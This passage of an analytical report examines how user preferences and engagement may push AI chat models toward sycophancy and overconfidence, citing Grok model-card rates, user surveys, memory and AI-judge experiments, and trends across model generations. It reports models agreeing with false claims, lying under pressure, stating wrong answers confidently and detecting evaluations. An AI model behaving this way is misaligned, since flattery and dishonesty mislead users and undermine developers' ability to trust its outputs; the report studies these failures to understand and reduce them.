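Elon Musk's company xAI released Grok 4.1 in November 2025 with unusually direct evidence about the model's popularity and behaviour. xAI's *Grok 4.1* (2025) describes training to improve the model's style, personality and helpfulness, with other AI models as graders. For two weeks, the company quietly gave early versions to some users and compared the new answers with the old model's in blind tests. Users preferred the new answers 64.78% of the time, equivalent to a lead of about 106 points on Arena's scale.

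On Arena, the version that reasons before answering came first, 31 points ahead of the best model from any other company. That lead means winning about 54% of votes. The behaviour figures in the table come from xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025).

| Measure | Grok 4 | Grok 4.1, with reasoning | Grok 4.1, without reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena rank at launch | 33rd | 1st | 2nd |
| Sycophancy rate | 7% | 19% | 23% |
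| Dishonesty rate | 43% | 49% | 46% |

Sharma and colleagues devised the sycophancy test, in which a model answers a factual question that comes with a wrong suggestion from the user. The dishonesty test pressures a model to lie in 1,000 scenarios and checks separately what it believes. With that many scenarios, chance could explain a rise of three points but probably not one of six.

xAI wrote that training Grok 4.1 to be less sycophantic had worked. That may be true in comparison with the same model without this training, but the released model was still about three times as sycophantic as Grok 4. The company published the increase and released the model anyway, so its own measurements of sycophancy did not block the launch.

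The figures don't prove that sycophancy won votes. The version without reasoning was more sycophantic than the reasoning version but ranked below it. Arena's voters may also seldom suggest wrong answers, and so rarely see the behaviour that the test measures. It is more likely that training for an appealing personality raised both the model's popularity and its sycophancy. Ibrahim and colleagues similarly found that training for warmth made models agree with more false beliefs. A model can also improve on one kind of error while getting worse on another. xAI reported that Grok 4.1 invented fewer facts than an earlier fast model when both could search the web.

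xAI's later figures look far better. xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) gives a sycophancy rate of 0.04% and a dishonesty rate of 1.90%. But xAI had switched to an internal sycophancy test and had stopped counting obvious role-play as lying, so the results can't show how much the models improved. On the newer tests, Grok 4.5 had done slightly better than Grok 4.6, with 0.01% and 0.67%. The company also launched Grok 4.6 for coding and office work before adding it to its chat apps, which gave it less reason to please casual users.

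Meta has been the most open about using engagement to improve a product, but that product was its chat characters, which are meant to entertain. Google's parent company, Alphabet, tells investors how many people use its Gemini app, which shows that usage matters to the business but not how Google chooses between two versions of a model. Little is public about how Anthropic makes that choice either. Its early sycophancy test shows that it was looking for the problem, but not what it would do if a sycophantic model proved more popular. There is therefore too little public evidence to assume that Google or Anthropic makes decisions as OpenAI did in April 2025.

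### Why people choose an assistant

If people choose an assistant mainly for its price or because it is already on their phone, usage figures are a poor measure of both its quality and how much people like its manner.

Usage depends partly on distribution. Epoch AI found that Gemini's monthly users grew by about 30% between August and November 2025, while ChatGPT's grew by about 5%. Google has built Gemini into Search, so it can reach people who never chose a chatbot. Meta has likewise built its assistant into WhatsApp, Messenger and Instagram. The economist Ajay Agrawal told Kahn and colleagues that people were moving to Gemini partly because it was "baked into everything".

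Capability also matters, though perhaps not the kind developers advertise. In Epoch AI's survey of Americans, 58% of those who had used AI in the past week had used it to look up information, 30% to ask for advice, and only 18% for technical tasks, which many of the best-known benchmarks measure. Google had also released a popular image generator in August, so some of Gemini's new users may have come to make pictures.

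Epoch AI's figures give a rough idea of how much a chatbot's manner affects the time people spend using it. People who used the ChatGPT app spent about 17 minutes a day in it in November, 6% more than in March. Between those months, OpenAI replaced a flattering default model with a colder one. If flattery had a very large effect on time spent in the app, the average would probably have fallen. But new features or a change in who was using the app could have hidden an effect.

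Awan, Munaf and Noor (2026), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, asked users directly. They collected 388 responses in late 2025, mostly through Reddit forums and professional networks, and based most of their comparisons on a second wave of 237. Users rated nine possible reasons for adopting each assistant on a five-point scale:

| Assistant | Highest-rated reason | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Design of the interface | 4.06 |
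| DeepSeek | Word of mouth | 4.02 |
| Claude | Suitability for work tasks | 3.84 |
| Grok | Content policy | 3.69 |

Price mattered too. Of 69 people who paid for ChatGPT, fewer than half would have kept their plan if it cost 25% more. About a fifth would have switched to a competitor, and the rest would have moved to a cheaper plan or stopped using AI.

Switching seems easy, since 82% of those who gave complete answers used at least two assistants. This supports the view that dissatisfied users will leave. When Awan and colleagues asked what frustrated people most, 38 of 170 responses mentioned hallucination, more than any other problem, and only five mentioned sycophancy. Users evidently notice and dislike some invented facts. Sycophancy may have drawn few complaints because it bothers few people or because few recognise it.

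Which assistant people used first also seems to matter. Those who started with ChatGPT gave it an average satisfaction rating of 4.16 out of 5, compared with 2.82 among those who started with another assistant. Habit may explain part of the gap, but people who started with a rival may have had different needs.

The survey has two important limits. Four-fifths of its participants used AI daily, so they may be better than most people at spotting mistakes. Also, none of the nine reasons concerned an assistant's manner. People who chose "answer quality" may have meant that the answers were right or only that they sounded right, and the trust loop depends on that difference.

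Even so, price, distribution and features probably matter more in competition between companies than an assistant's tone does, so a company is unlikely to win the market through flattery or confident wording alone. But when a company compares two versions of its own model, both groups of users have the same app and pay the same price. The versions may also be about equally capable, as HH and its rivals probably were after OpenAI's screening. A difference in tone can therefore decide which version is released to all ChatGPT users, even if it barely affects how many people use ChatGPT.

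## Whether the loop tightens over time

The trust loop tightens if its gain rises, meaning that a change in a model's manner leads to a larger further change than the same change did before. The loop can do harm even if its gain does not rise, and a rise in gain doesn't necessarily send it out of control.

Suppose raters' tastes alone would make every new model sound 2 percentage points more confident than it should. Users also come to trust the previous model's manner, and their reactions add a fraction of that model's total excess confidence, called the gain, to the next model. With a gain of 0.5, the first model is 2 points too confident, the second is 2 + 0.5 × 2 = 3 points too confident, and the third is 3.5. For any gain below 1, the excess settles at 2/(1 − gain) points.

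| Gain | After 3 releases | After 5 releases | After 10 releases | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.5 points | 3.9 points | 4.0 points | 4 points |
| 0.9 | 5.4 points | 8.2 points | 13.0 points | 20 points |
| 1.1 | 6.6 points | 12.2 points | 31.9 points | Keeps growing |

After three releases, the shifts produced by gains of 0.9 and 1.1 differ by little more than a point, so a developer could easily mistake a runaway loop for one that will level off. A small rise in the gain also matters more when the gain is already high. Raising it from 0.5 to 0.55 increases the eventual shift from 4 points to 4.4, while raising it from 0.9 to 0.95 increases the shift from 20 points to 40.

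The gain depends on three links: how much a model's manner affects trust, how much trust affects users' reactions, and how much those reactions affect the next model. Modest changes to several links could matter when combined. If the gain is 0.6 and each link becomes 10% stronger, the gain rises to about 0.8 and the eventual shift grows from 5 points to about 10.

Nobody has measured how much the loop strengthens or weakens with each cycle. To do so, a researcher would have to trace how a change in one model's manner affects users' trust and reactions, and how those in turn shape the next model, while ruling out other causes. The available evidence covers only individual links in this chain.

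### Answers that users can no longer check

As models take on harder work, fewer users can judge the results. Most people can check a converted recipe but not a long legal analysis. As users check less, they fall further below the rate at which bluffing stops being advantageous, and their trust depends more on how the model presents its answers.

Better models can have the same effect. If 40% of an assistant's answers are wrong, a user who checks one answer in 20 will find a mistake about once every 50 answers. If only 12% are wrong, she will find one about every 167 answers, and if she then halves her checking, about every 333. Much of her extra trust is justified, because the assistant has improved, but she would also take longer to notice if a new version presented guesses as facts more often.

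Checking the facts in an answer doesn't always help. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, ordinary models behaved much like a model instructed to confirm the user's hypothesis, choosing true examples that fitted it. A user who verified every example would find nothing wrong, yet would become surer of the hypothesis because she never saw a counterexample. The paper warns that this can "manufacture certainty where there should be doubt". This can happen even if the assistant doesn't sound confident.

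*Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) describes research in which models lost track of earlier parts of long conversations but still sounded just as confident, sometimes contradicting facts from earlier turns. Few users reread a long conversation to look for contradictions.

### Assistants that remember their users

A developer needs months to turn users' reactions into a new model, but an assistant with memory can adapt to one person by the next conversation. A personal version of the loop can therefore repeat many times between releases.

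In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) tested part of this personal loop for Meta. They wrote 3,298 messages in the voices of invented people and sent them to 14 models with and without information about the person. They then measured how often the models agreed with messages that they should have corrected or qualified.

| What the model saw before the message | Change in inappropriate agreement |
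|---|---|
| A one-paragraph profile of the person | +7.0 points |
| The profile, then a long conversation with the same person | +3.5 points |
| The profile, then a long technical conversation | +2.4 points |
| A long personal conversation without a profile | +1.7 to +2.6 points |
| A long technical conversation without a profile | −1.5 points |

The profile made all 14 models more agreeable, by between 0.3 points (Claude 4.6 Opus) and 21.4 points (GPT-4o Mini). A profile of somebody else made little difference, so the models were responding to the match between the profile and the message. But the profiles were more complete than real memories often are. The experiment also stopped after one reply, so it can't show whether agreement leads people to reveal more about themselves and so makes the next reply more agreeable still.

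How an assistant stores memories also affects how sycophantic it is. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) reports that models with memory systems were more sycophantic than models that reread the old conversations. Much of the increase came from the step that extracts memories. One proposed remedy is to store the assistant's side of the conversation as well, which suggests that some systems keep a user's misconception without the assistant's correction.

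Memory doesn't always make models more agreeable. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) linked memory profiles to more agreement but found no increase in Llama 4 Scout, perhaps because that model was bad at building profiles. Kelley and Riedl (2026), in *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, found that personalisation generally made nine models more emotionally supportive. It also made them more likely to challenge the user's assumptions when they acted as advisers, but more likely to abandon their positions when they acted as the user's social equals. Memory may therefore tighten the loop for a companion app while loosening it for an assistant that gives professional advice.

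### More users and more data

As a product grows, it collects more clicks, which give the developer a more precise measure of people's tastes but don't by themselves change those tastes. More clicks may also allow more frequent releases, in which case the loop would run faster without each cycle having a stronger effect.

More worryingly, people who dislike a model's manner may leave. For example, an assistant might have 100 users, of whom 60 prefer confident answers and 40 prefer hedged ones. If 5% of the first group and 15% of the second stop using it, 57 and 34 remain. The share who prefer confident answers rises from 60% to about 63% without anyone changing their mind.

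Who supplies the data probably matters more than how much there is. Bhattacharjee and colleagues measured how much more often people chose the more agreeable answer than the less agreeable one in three sets of human preferences. The difference was 8.6 points among Arena's voters, 10.6 among crowdworkers whose choices Anthropic had collected, and only 1.5 in Community Alignment, a dataset of choices by people recruited in five countries to capture diverse values. When a user had made an invalid moral or personal claim, Arena's voters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment's raters slightly favoured the less agreeable one.

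A developer that replaces recruited raters with ordinary users' clicks might therefore strengthen the link between trust and training. However, the three datasets differed in questions, models and instructions as well as raters, so the difference in raters may not account for all of the gap. The preference for agreement was also often strongest where agreement was appropriate.

### AI judges with similar tastes

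Many developers now use AI models to grade answers in training. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested whether well-meant grading instructions could reward sycophancy. They chose 20 values, such as supportiveness and empathy, and asked Claude Opus to write instructions for grading answers on each. Their request didn't mention sycophancy, but the instructions for "social harmony" rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

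The researchers then trained copies of a small Llama model, using an AI judge that emphasised either a value or its opposite. After 1,000 training steps, the copies whose judge emphasised the value agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time on average, compared with 36.9% for the copies whose judge emphasised its opposite. That 3-point gap had grown from 0.3 points at step 10 and 1.7 at step 500. But the researchers had picked values that were likely to increase sycophancy, and when they tested 20 values chosen at random, some increased it and others reduced it. The experiment therefore shows that AI judges can make a model more sycophantic, but doesn't show that they usually do.

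Even a biased AI judge doesn't necessarily tighten the loop. Its biases don't change when users become more trusting, so they add to the constant push rather than to the gain. In the example at the start of this section, raising the push from 2 points to 3 while the gain stays at 0.5 increases the eventual shift from 4 points to 6. A developer that replaced users' votes with AI judges could lower the gain and still end up with a worse model. The gain would rise only if the developer kept retraining the judge on users' latest reactions.

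### Advertising

A subscriber who sends twice as many messages costs the developer more to serve but pays the same fee. With advertising, each extra conversation can earn money, so the developer has a stronger reason to let engagement guide training. Papakonstantinou and colleagues see a precedent in social media. They argue that engagement there was a poor measure of users' wellbeing from the start and became the target because it tracked revenue.

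OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would test advertising in ChatGPT, and began doing so in the United States the next month. It promised that advertisements would not influence answers and that it would not optimise for time spent. Anthropic promised in February to keep Claude free of advertising. These promises address the most obvious dangers, but OpenAI's promise about time spent doesn't cover return visits, which the company already tracks and which create more chances to show advertisements. A subscription business also has an incentive to encourage return visits, because subscribers who stop returning eventually cancel.

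### When checking costs too much

Trust can also fall, and researchers have recently built two mathematical models of when it does. *Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) defines trust as checking less often. In its main example, a user deals with one developer for ten rounds. A safe product is worth 4 points a round to the user and an unsafe one −0.8. The developer earns 4 points whenever the user adopts its product. It loses 0.5 points if it makes the product safe and incurs a penalty, such as a fine, if it sells an unsafe one.

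Some users never check and some never adopt AI. Others check every round and leave if they find the product unsafe. More trusting users check until they have seen three safe rounds, then check only a quarter of the time. Over time, users and developers copy those who are doing better.

With a penalty of 0.1, a developer whose customers never check earns 3.5 points a round from a safe product and 3.9 from an unsafe one. If they do check, the unsafe product sells only once in ten rounds and earns an average of 0.39 points a round. Under the model's formulas, the safe product earns more as long as more than about 11% of customers check, so a minority who check can protect everyone else.

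Each careful user would do better to leave the checking to others. When users lost few points per check, developers kept their products safe. When users lost 0.5 points per check, they relaxed while products were safe, developers then cut corners, and users became careful again. When users lost 1 point per check, too few of them checked, developers stopped making safe products, and most users eventually gave up on AI.

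Safe and widely used AI is a stable outcome if the penalty exceeds the cost of safety. If the penalty is smaller, unsafe AI can also remain in wide use, as long as it still does users more good than harm. A chatbot that is sometimes overconfident probably fits this description, since it can still be worth using. People might never abandon it, so developers might never have to fix the overconfidence.

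Bashir and colleagues also simulated users and developers who learned by trial and error. Safe products persisted at higher checking costs in these simulations, because random experimentation kept some users careful. When everyone experimented 10% of the time, 56% of developers still made safe products at a checking cost of 2 points.

The model leaves out much of what makes chatbots hard to judge. In the model, a check always reveals the truth, all users face the same costs, and developers don't compete for the same customer. Still, it shows that a loop of trust and declining safety can move in cycles instead of tightening steadily.

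### When usage hides the problem

*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, describes a "trust trap" in which people keep using an assistant that is leading them astray. Its model represents three things as points in a space of values: what a person currently values, the assistant's estimate of those values, and the values that would serve the person best as society changes. In the model, the assistant's estimate follows the person's values but also pulls the person back towards their past values, while experience pulls the person towards the values that would serve them best.

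People in the model use the assistant more when its picture of them is accurate. They don't consider whether its advice suits the world, so they and the assistant can both fall behind as the world changes, without people using it less.

If the best values move at a steady speed, the person ends up behind them by a distance of

speed × (a + m)/(m × e),

where a is the strength of the assistant's pull, m is how fast its picture of the person updates, and e is how fast the person learns from experience. With the researchers' default settings and a speed of 0.002 per step, someone whom the assistant doesn't influence ends up 0.04 units behind. The default pull doubles the distance to 0.08, and a pull five times as strong raises it to 0.24. Yet the assistant's picture is always only 0.02 units behind the person, so the probability of use is 99.8% in every case. A developer who looked only at usage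 would see no difference.

Sycophancy makes the trap harder to escape by hiding the mismatch between the person and the assistant's picture of them. In the researchers' formula, a mismatch of 0.5 units normally gives a 29% probability of use, but a sycophancy level of 0.8 raises it to 78%.

These results depend on strong assumptions. The model concerns values rather than factual confidence, uses no data from real people, and leaves out both the assistant's capability and any developer who retrains it in response to usage. It therefore shows how return visits could mislead a developer, but not how much they do.

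The two models reach different results largely because users in Bashir and colleagues' model can spend resources to find out the truth, while users in Tomašev and colleagues' model respond only to how well the assistant fits them. Real users do both to some extent.

### Tasks with visible results

Developers can weaken the loop by training models on tasks that software can grade, such as mathematics problems and computer programs. A program's test results do not depend on how pleasing the model's replies are. Giving these tasks more weight in training reduces the influence of users' reactions on the next model.

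A new version of a model can become much more cautious without answering more questions correctly. In results from early 2026, Artificial Analysis reported that Gemini 3 Pro answered 56% of its factual questions correctly and Gemini 3.1 Pro 55%. But the score that penalises errors rose from 16 to 33, which means wrong answers fell from about 40% of questions to 22%. The figures don't show what Google changed, so they can't establish that training on checkable tasks caused the drop.

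Training on checkable tasks can also make models overconfident. *It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency* (2026) notes that calibration can deteriorate further after reinforcement learning. Such training may therefore weaken the loop while adding to the constant push toward overconfidence, unless the developer also rewards calibration.

Agents, which carry out tasks in many steps with little supervision, can make users' trust depend less on how an AI sounds. If an agent books a train for the wrong day, the passenger will find out, however confident the agent sounded. But a mistake in a market analysis written by an agent may not be visible, and the longer the work, the more tempting it is to read only the summary.

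Business customers can test models before they buy, but they have less direct influence on training than other users. By default, OpenAI doesn't train on data from its business products, so these customers' corrections aren't added to the preference data that includes other users' clicks. They influence the loop mainly by deciding what to buy.

### Regulators, certifiers and fiduciary duties

Outside pressure could weaken any of the links. In Bashir and colleagues' model, penalties work if they exceed what a developer saves by being careless. In practice, their effect also depends on the chance of being caught. A $50 million fine with a 10% chance of detection costs a developer $5 million on average, which wouldn't justify spending $10 million on better calibration to avoid it.

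The US Federal Trade Commission confirmed in October 2026 that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law. CBS News reported that the agency wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. The investigation makes a penalty more likely, but a regulator could more easily prove that a company hid an incident than that its chatbot sounded slightly too sure.

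State laws on chatbots have so far aimed more at dependence than at accuracy. California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, which took effect in January 2026, requires operators to remind users they know are children, at least every three hours, that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break. These reminders could weaken the link between trust and engagement for those users, but they do not make wrong answers sound less certain.

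Certification would let one organisation check a product on behalf of many users, which could make their trust depend less on the product's manner. Papakonstantinou and colleagues want certifiers to study the effects of products in actual use, partly because models increasingly detect when someone is testing them. They also want monitoring to continue after release. An annual inspection would probably have missed the flattering version of GPT-4o, which OpenAI released and withdrew within a week. But a certificate could do harm if people stopped checking answers because of it, when the certifier had never tested those answers.

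Lange's proposal targets the link between users' reactions and training. If developers owe users a fiduciary's loyalty, a developer whose engagement metrics conflict with users' interests must eliminate the conflict, neutralise it or stop the activity. It might, for example, remove return rates from its training and release decisions, or give the final decision to people with no stake in growth. Users wouldn't have to prove harm, which would help when the harm is slight overconfidence spread across millions of answers.

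Lange thinks these duties already apply to a general assistant that someone has used for months and trusted with personal information. But this is an ethical argument that draws on law, and a court might not accept it. It also may not cover models that people download and run themselves.

### What has happened across model generations

If the loop were tightening quickly, newer models should be more sycophantic or overconfident than older ones. *The Granularity Gap* (Keough, 2026) looked for this trend in eight Gemini models from three generations. The models answered 350 prompts that invited flattery, agreement with false claims or approval of bad behaviour. An AI judge rated the answers for sycophancy and untruthfulness from 1 to 5 (worst).

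| Gemini generation | Average sycophancy without special instructions | Correlation between sycophancy and untruthfulness, all conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 1.90 | 0.30 |
| 2.5 | 2.64 | 0.41 |
| 3.0 | 2.01 | 0.50 |

Sycophancy rose sharply and then fell almost back to where it had started, so the audit doesn't show a steady trend. The correlation rose each time, which suggests that sycophantic answers had also become more likely to be inaccurate. This result is weaker than it looks, because 94% of answers got the best possible score for truthfulness and the correlation depends on the few that didn't. The judge was one of the Gemini models in the audit, and Keough checked its ratings against those of only five people: Keough, three family members and one other person.

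Conlon and Schwardmann's comparison of 102 other models covers many more companies. The first few models were somewhat less sycophantic than later ones, but since 2024 sycophancy has changed by only −0.24 percentage points a year, which is indistinguishable from zero. Given the uncertainty in that estimate, it could be rising by at most about 1.3 points a year. A loop with a gain below 1 would produce an early rise followed by a plateau, but so would a stronger loop if developers kept correcting its effects.

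Their test used only each model's first reply to a standard message. Sycophancy is still common in longer conversations. *FIGS* (2026) reports that eight recent models failed between 26.2% (Grok 4.6) and 64.4% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) of its tests. xAI had measured Grok 4.6's sycophancy rate at 0.04% on its own, easier test.

Simple instructions also reduce sycophancy. Keough found that telling Gemini models to put truth before agreement cut their average sycophancy score from 2.21 to 1.16. A similar instruction reduced sycophancy in every model *FIGS* covered, but made most of them more likely to withhold appropriate support. Developers can evidently make their models less sycophantic, but with some loss of warmth that users may notice.

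Trends in confidence are harder to follow because developers rarely publish calibration figures. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* surveyed the reports that accompanied major models after GPT-4, including GPT-5.5, Claude 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4.1, and found that none included a measure of calibration.

Results from outside tests are mixed. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) asked 15 models to state their confidence on 200 questions. Larger models and those that reasoned for longer were generally better calibrated, but newer models weren't always better than older ones. Claude Opus 4.6 was consistently underconfident, whereas the loop should produce overconfidence. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) had GPT, Claude and Gemini models judge whether a text supported a claim. The newest models' verdicts fitted their stated confidence more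 closely, but only with prompts the researchers had designed for this purpose.

These tests asked for a number, so better scores don't rule out more confident wording in ordinary answers.

Scores that penalise errors can mislead in another way. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 33 on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, and Claude Fable 5.1 later scored 43. Claude scored higher because it answered more questions correctly, but when it didn't answer correctly, it gave a wrong answer rather than declining to answer about 73% of the time, compared with 49% for Gemini.

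The evidence therefore gives little support to the idea that models are rapidly becoming more sycophantic or overconfident. The loop could still be strong, because nobody knows how much worse the models would be if developers had stopped correcting them.

### Looser in some domains, tighter in others

An average across all uses could also hide opposite trends. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with verifiable results and its performance on open-ended ones. The trend in the loop may also differ between these two kinds of task. Developers can use tests to train a model to write software, but to train it to give advice about a quarrel, they have to rely on users' reactions or AI judges.

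If the gain were 0.3 for software and 0.9 for personal advice, a constant push of 2 points would eventually make the model about 3 points too confident about software and 20 points too confident about personal advice. If four-fifths of a developer's test questions were about software and the rest about personal advice, the model's average overconfidence on the test would be only about 6 points.

So far, the evidence that the loop is loosening on checkable tasks is stronger than the evidence that it is tightening on open-ended ones. Conlon and Schwardmann found no rise in sycophancy since 2024 in a test where many of the decisions had no right answer. However, their test didn't include memory, and the loop seems most likely to tighten in companion apps with good memory.

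Success in one domain might also tighten the loop in another. Someone whose assistant writes working software has good reason to trust it with software, but may then also accept its view of a quarrel without much thought. Dhuliawala and colleagues found that confident errors in one subject lowered people's trust in another, and gains in trust may carry over too. A developer could test this by giving some users a better programming model while leaving its personal advice unchanged, then comparing how often they and other users question that advice.
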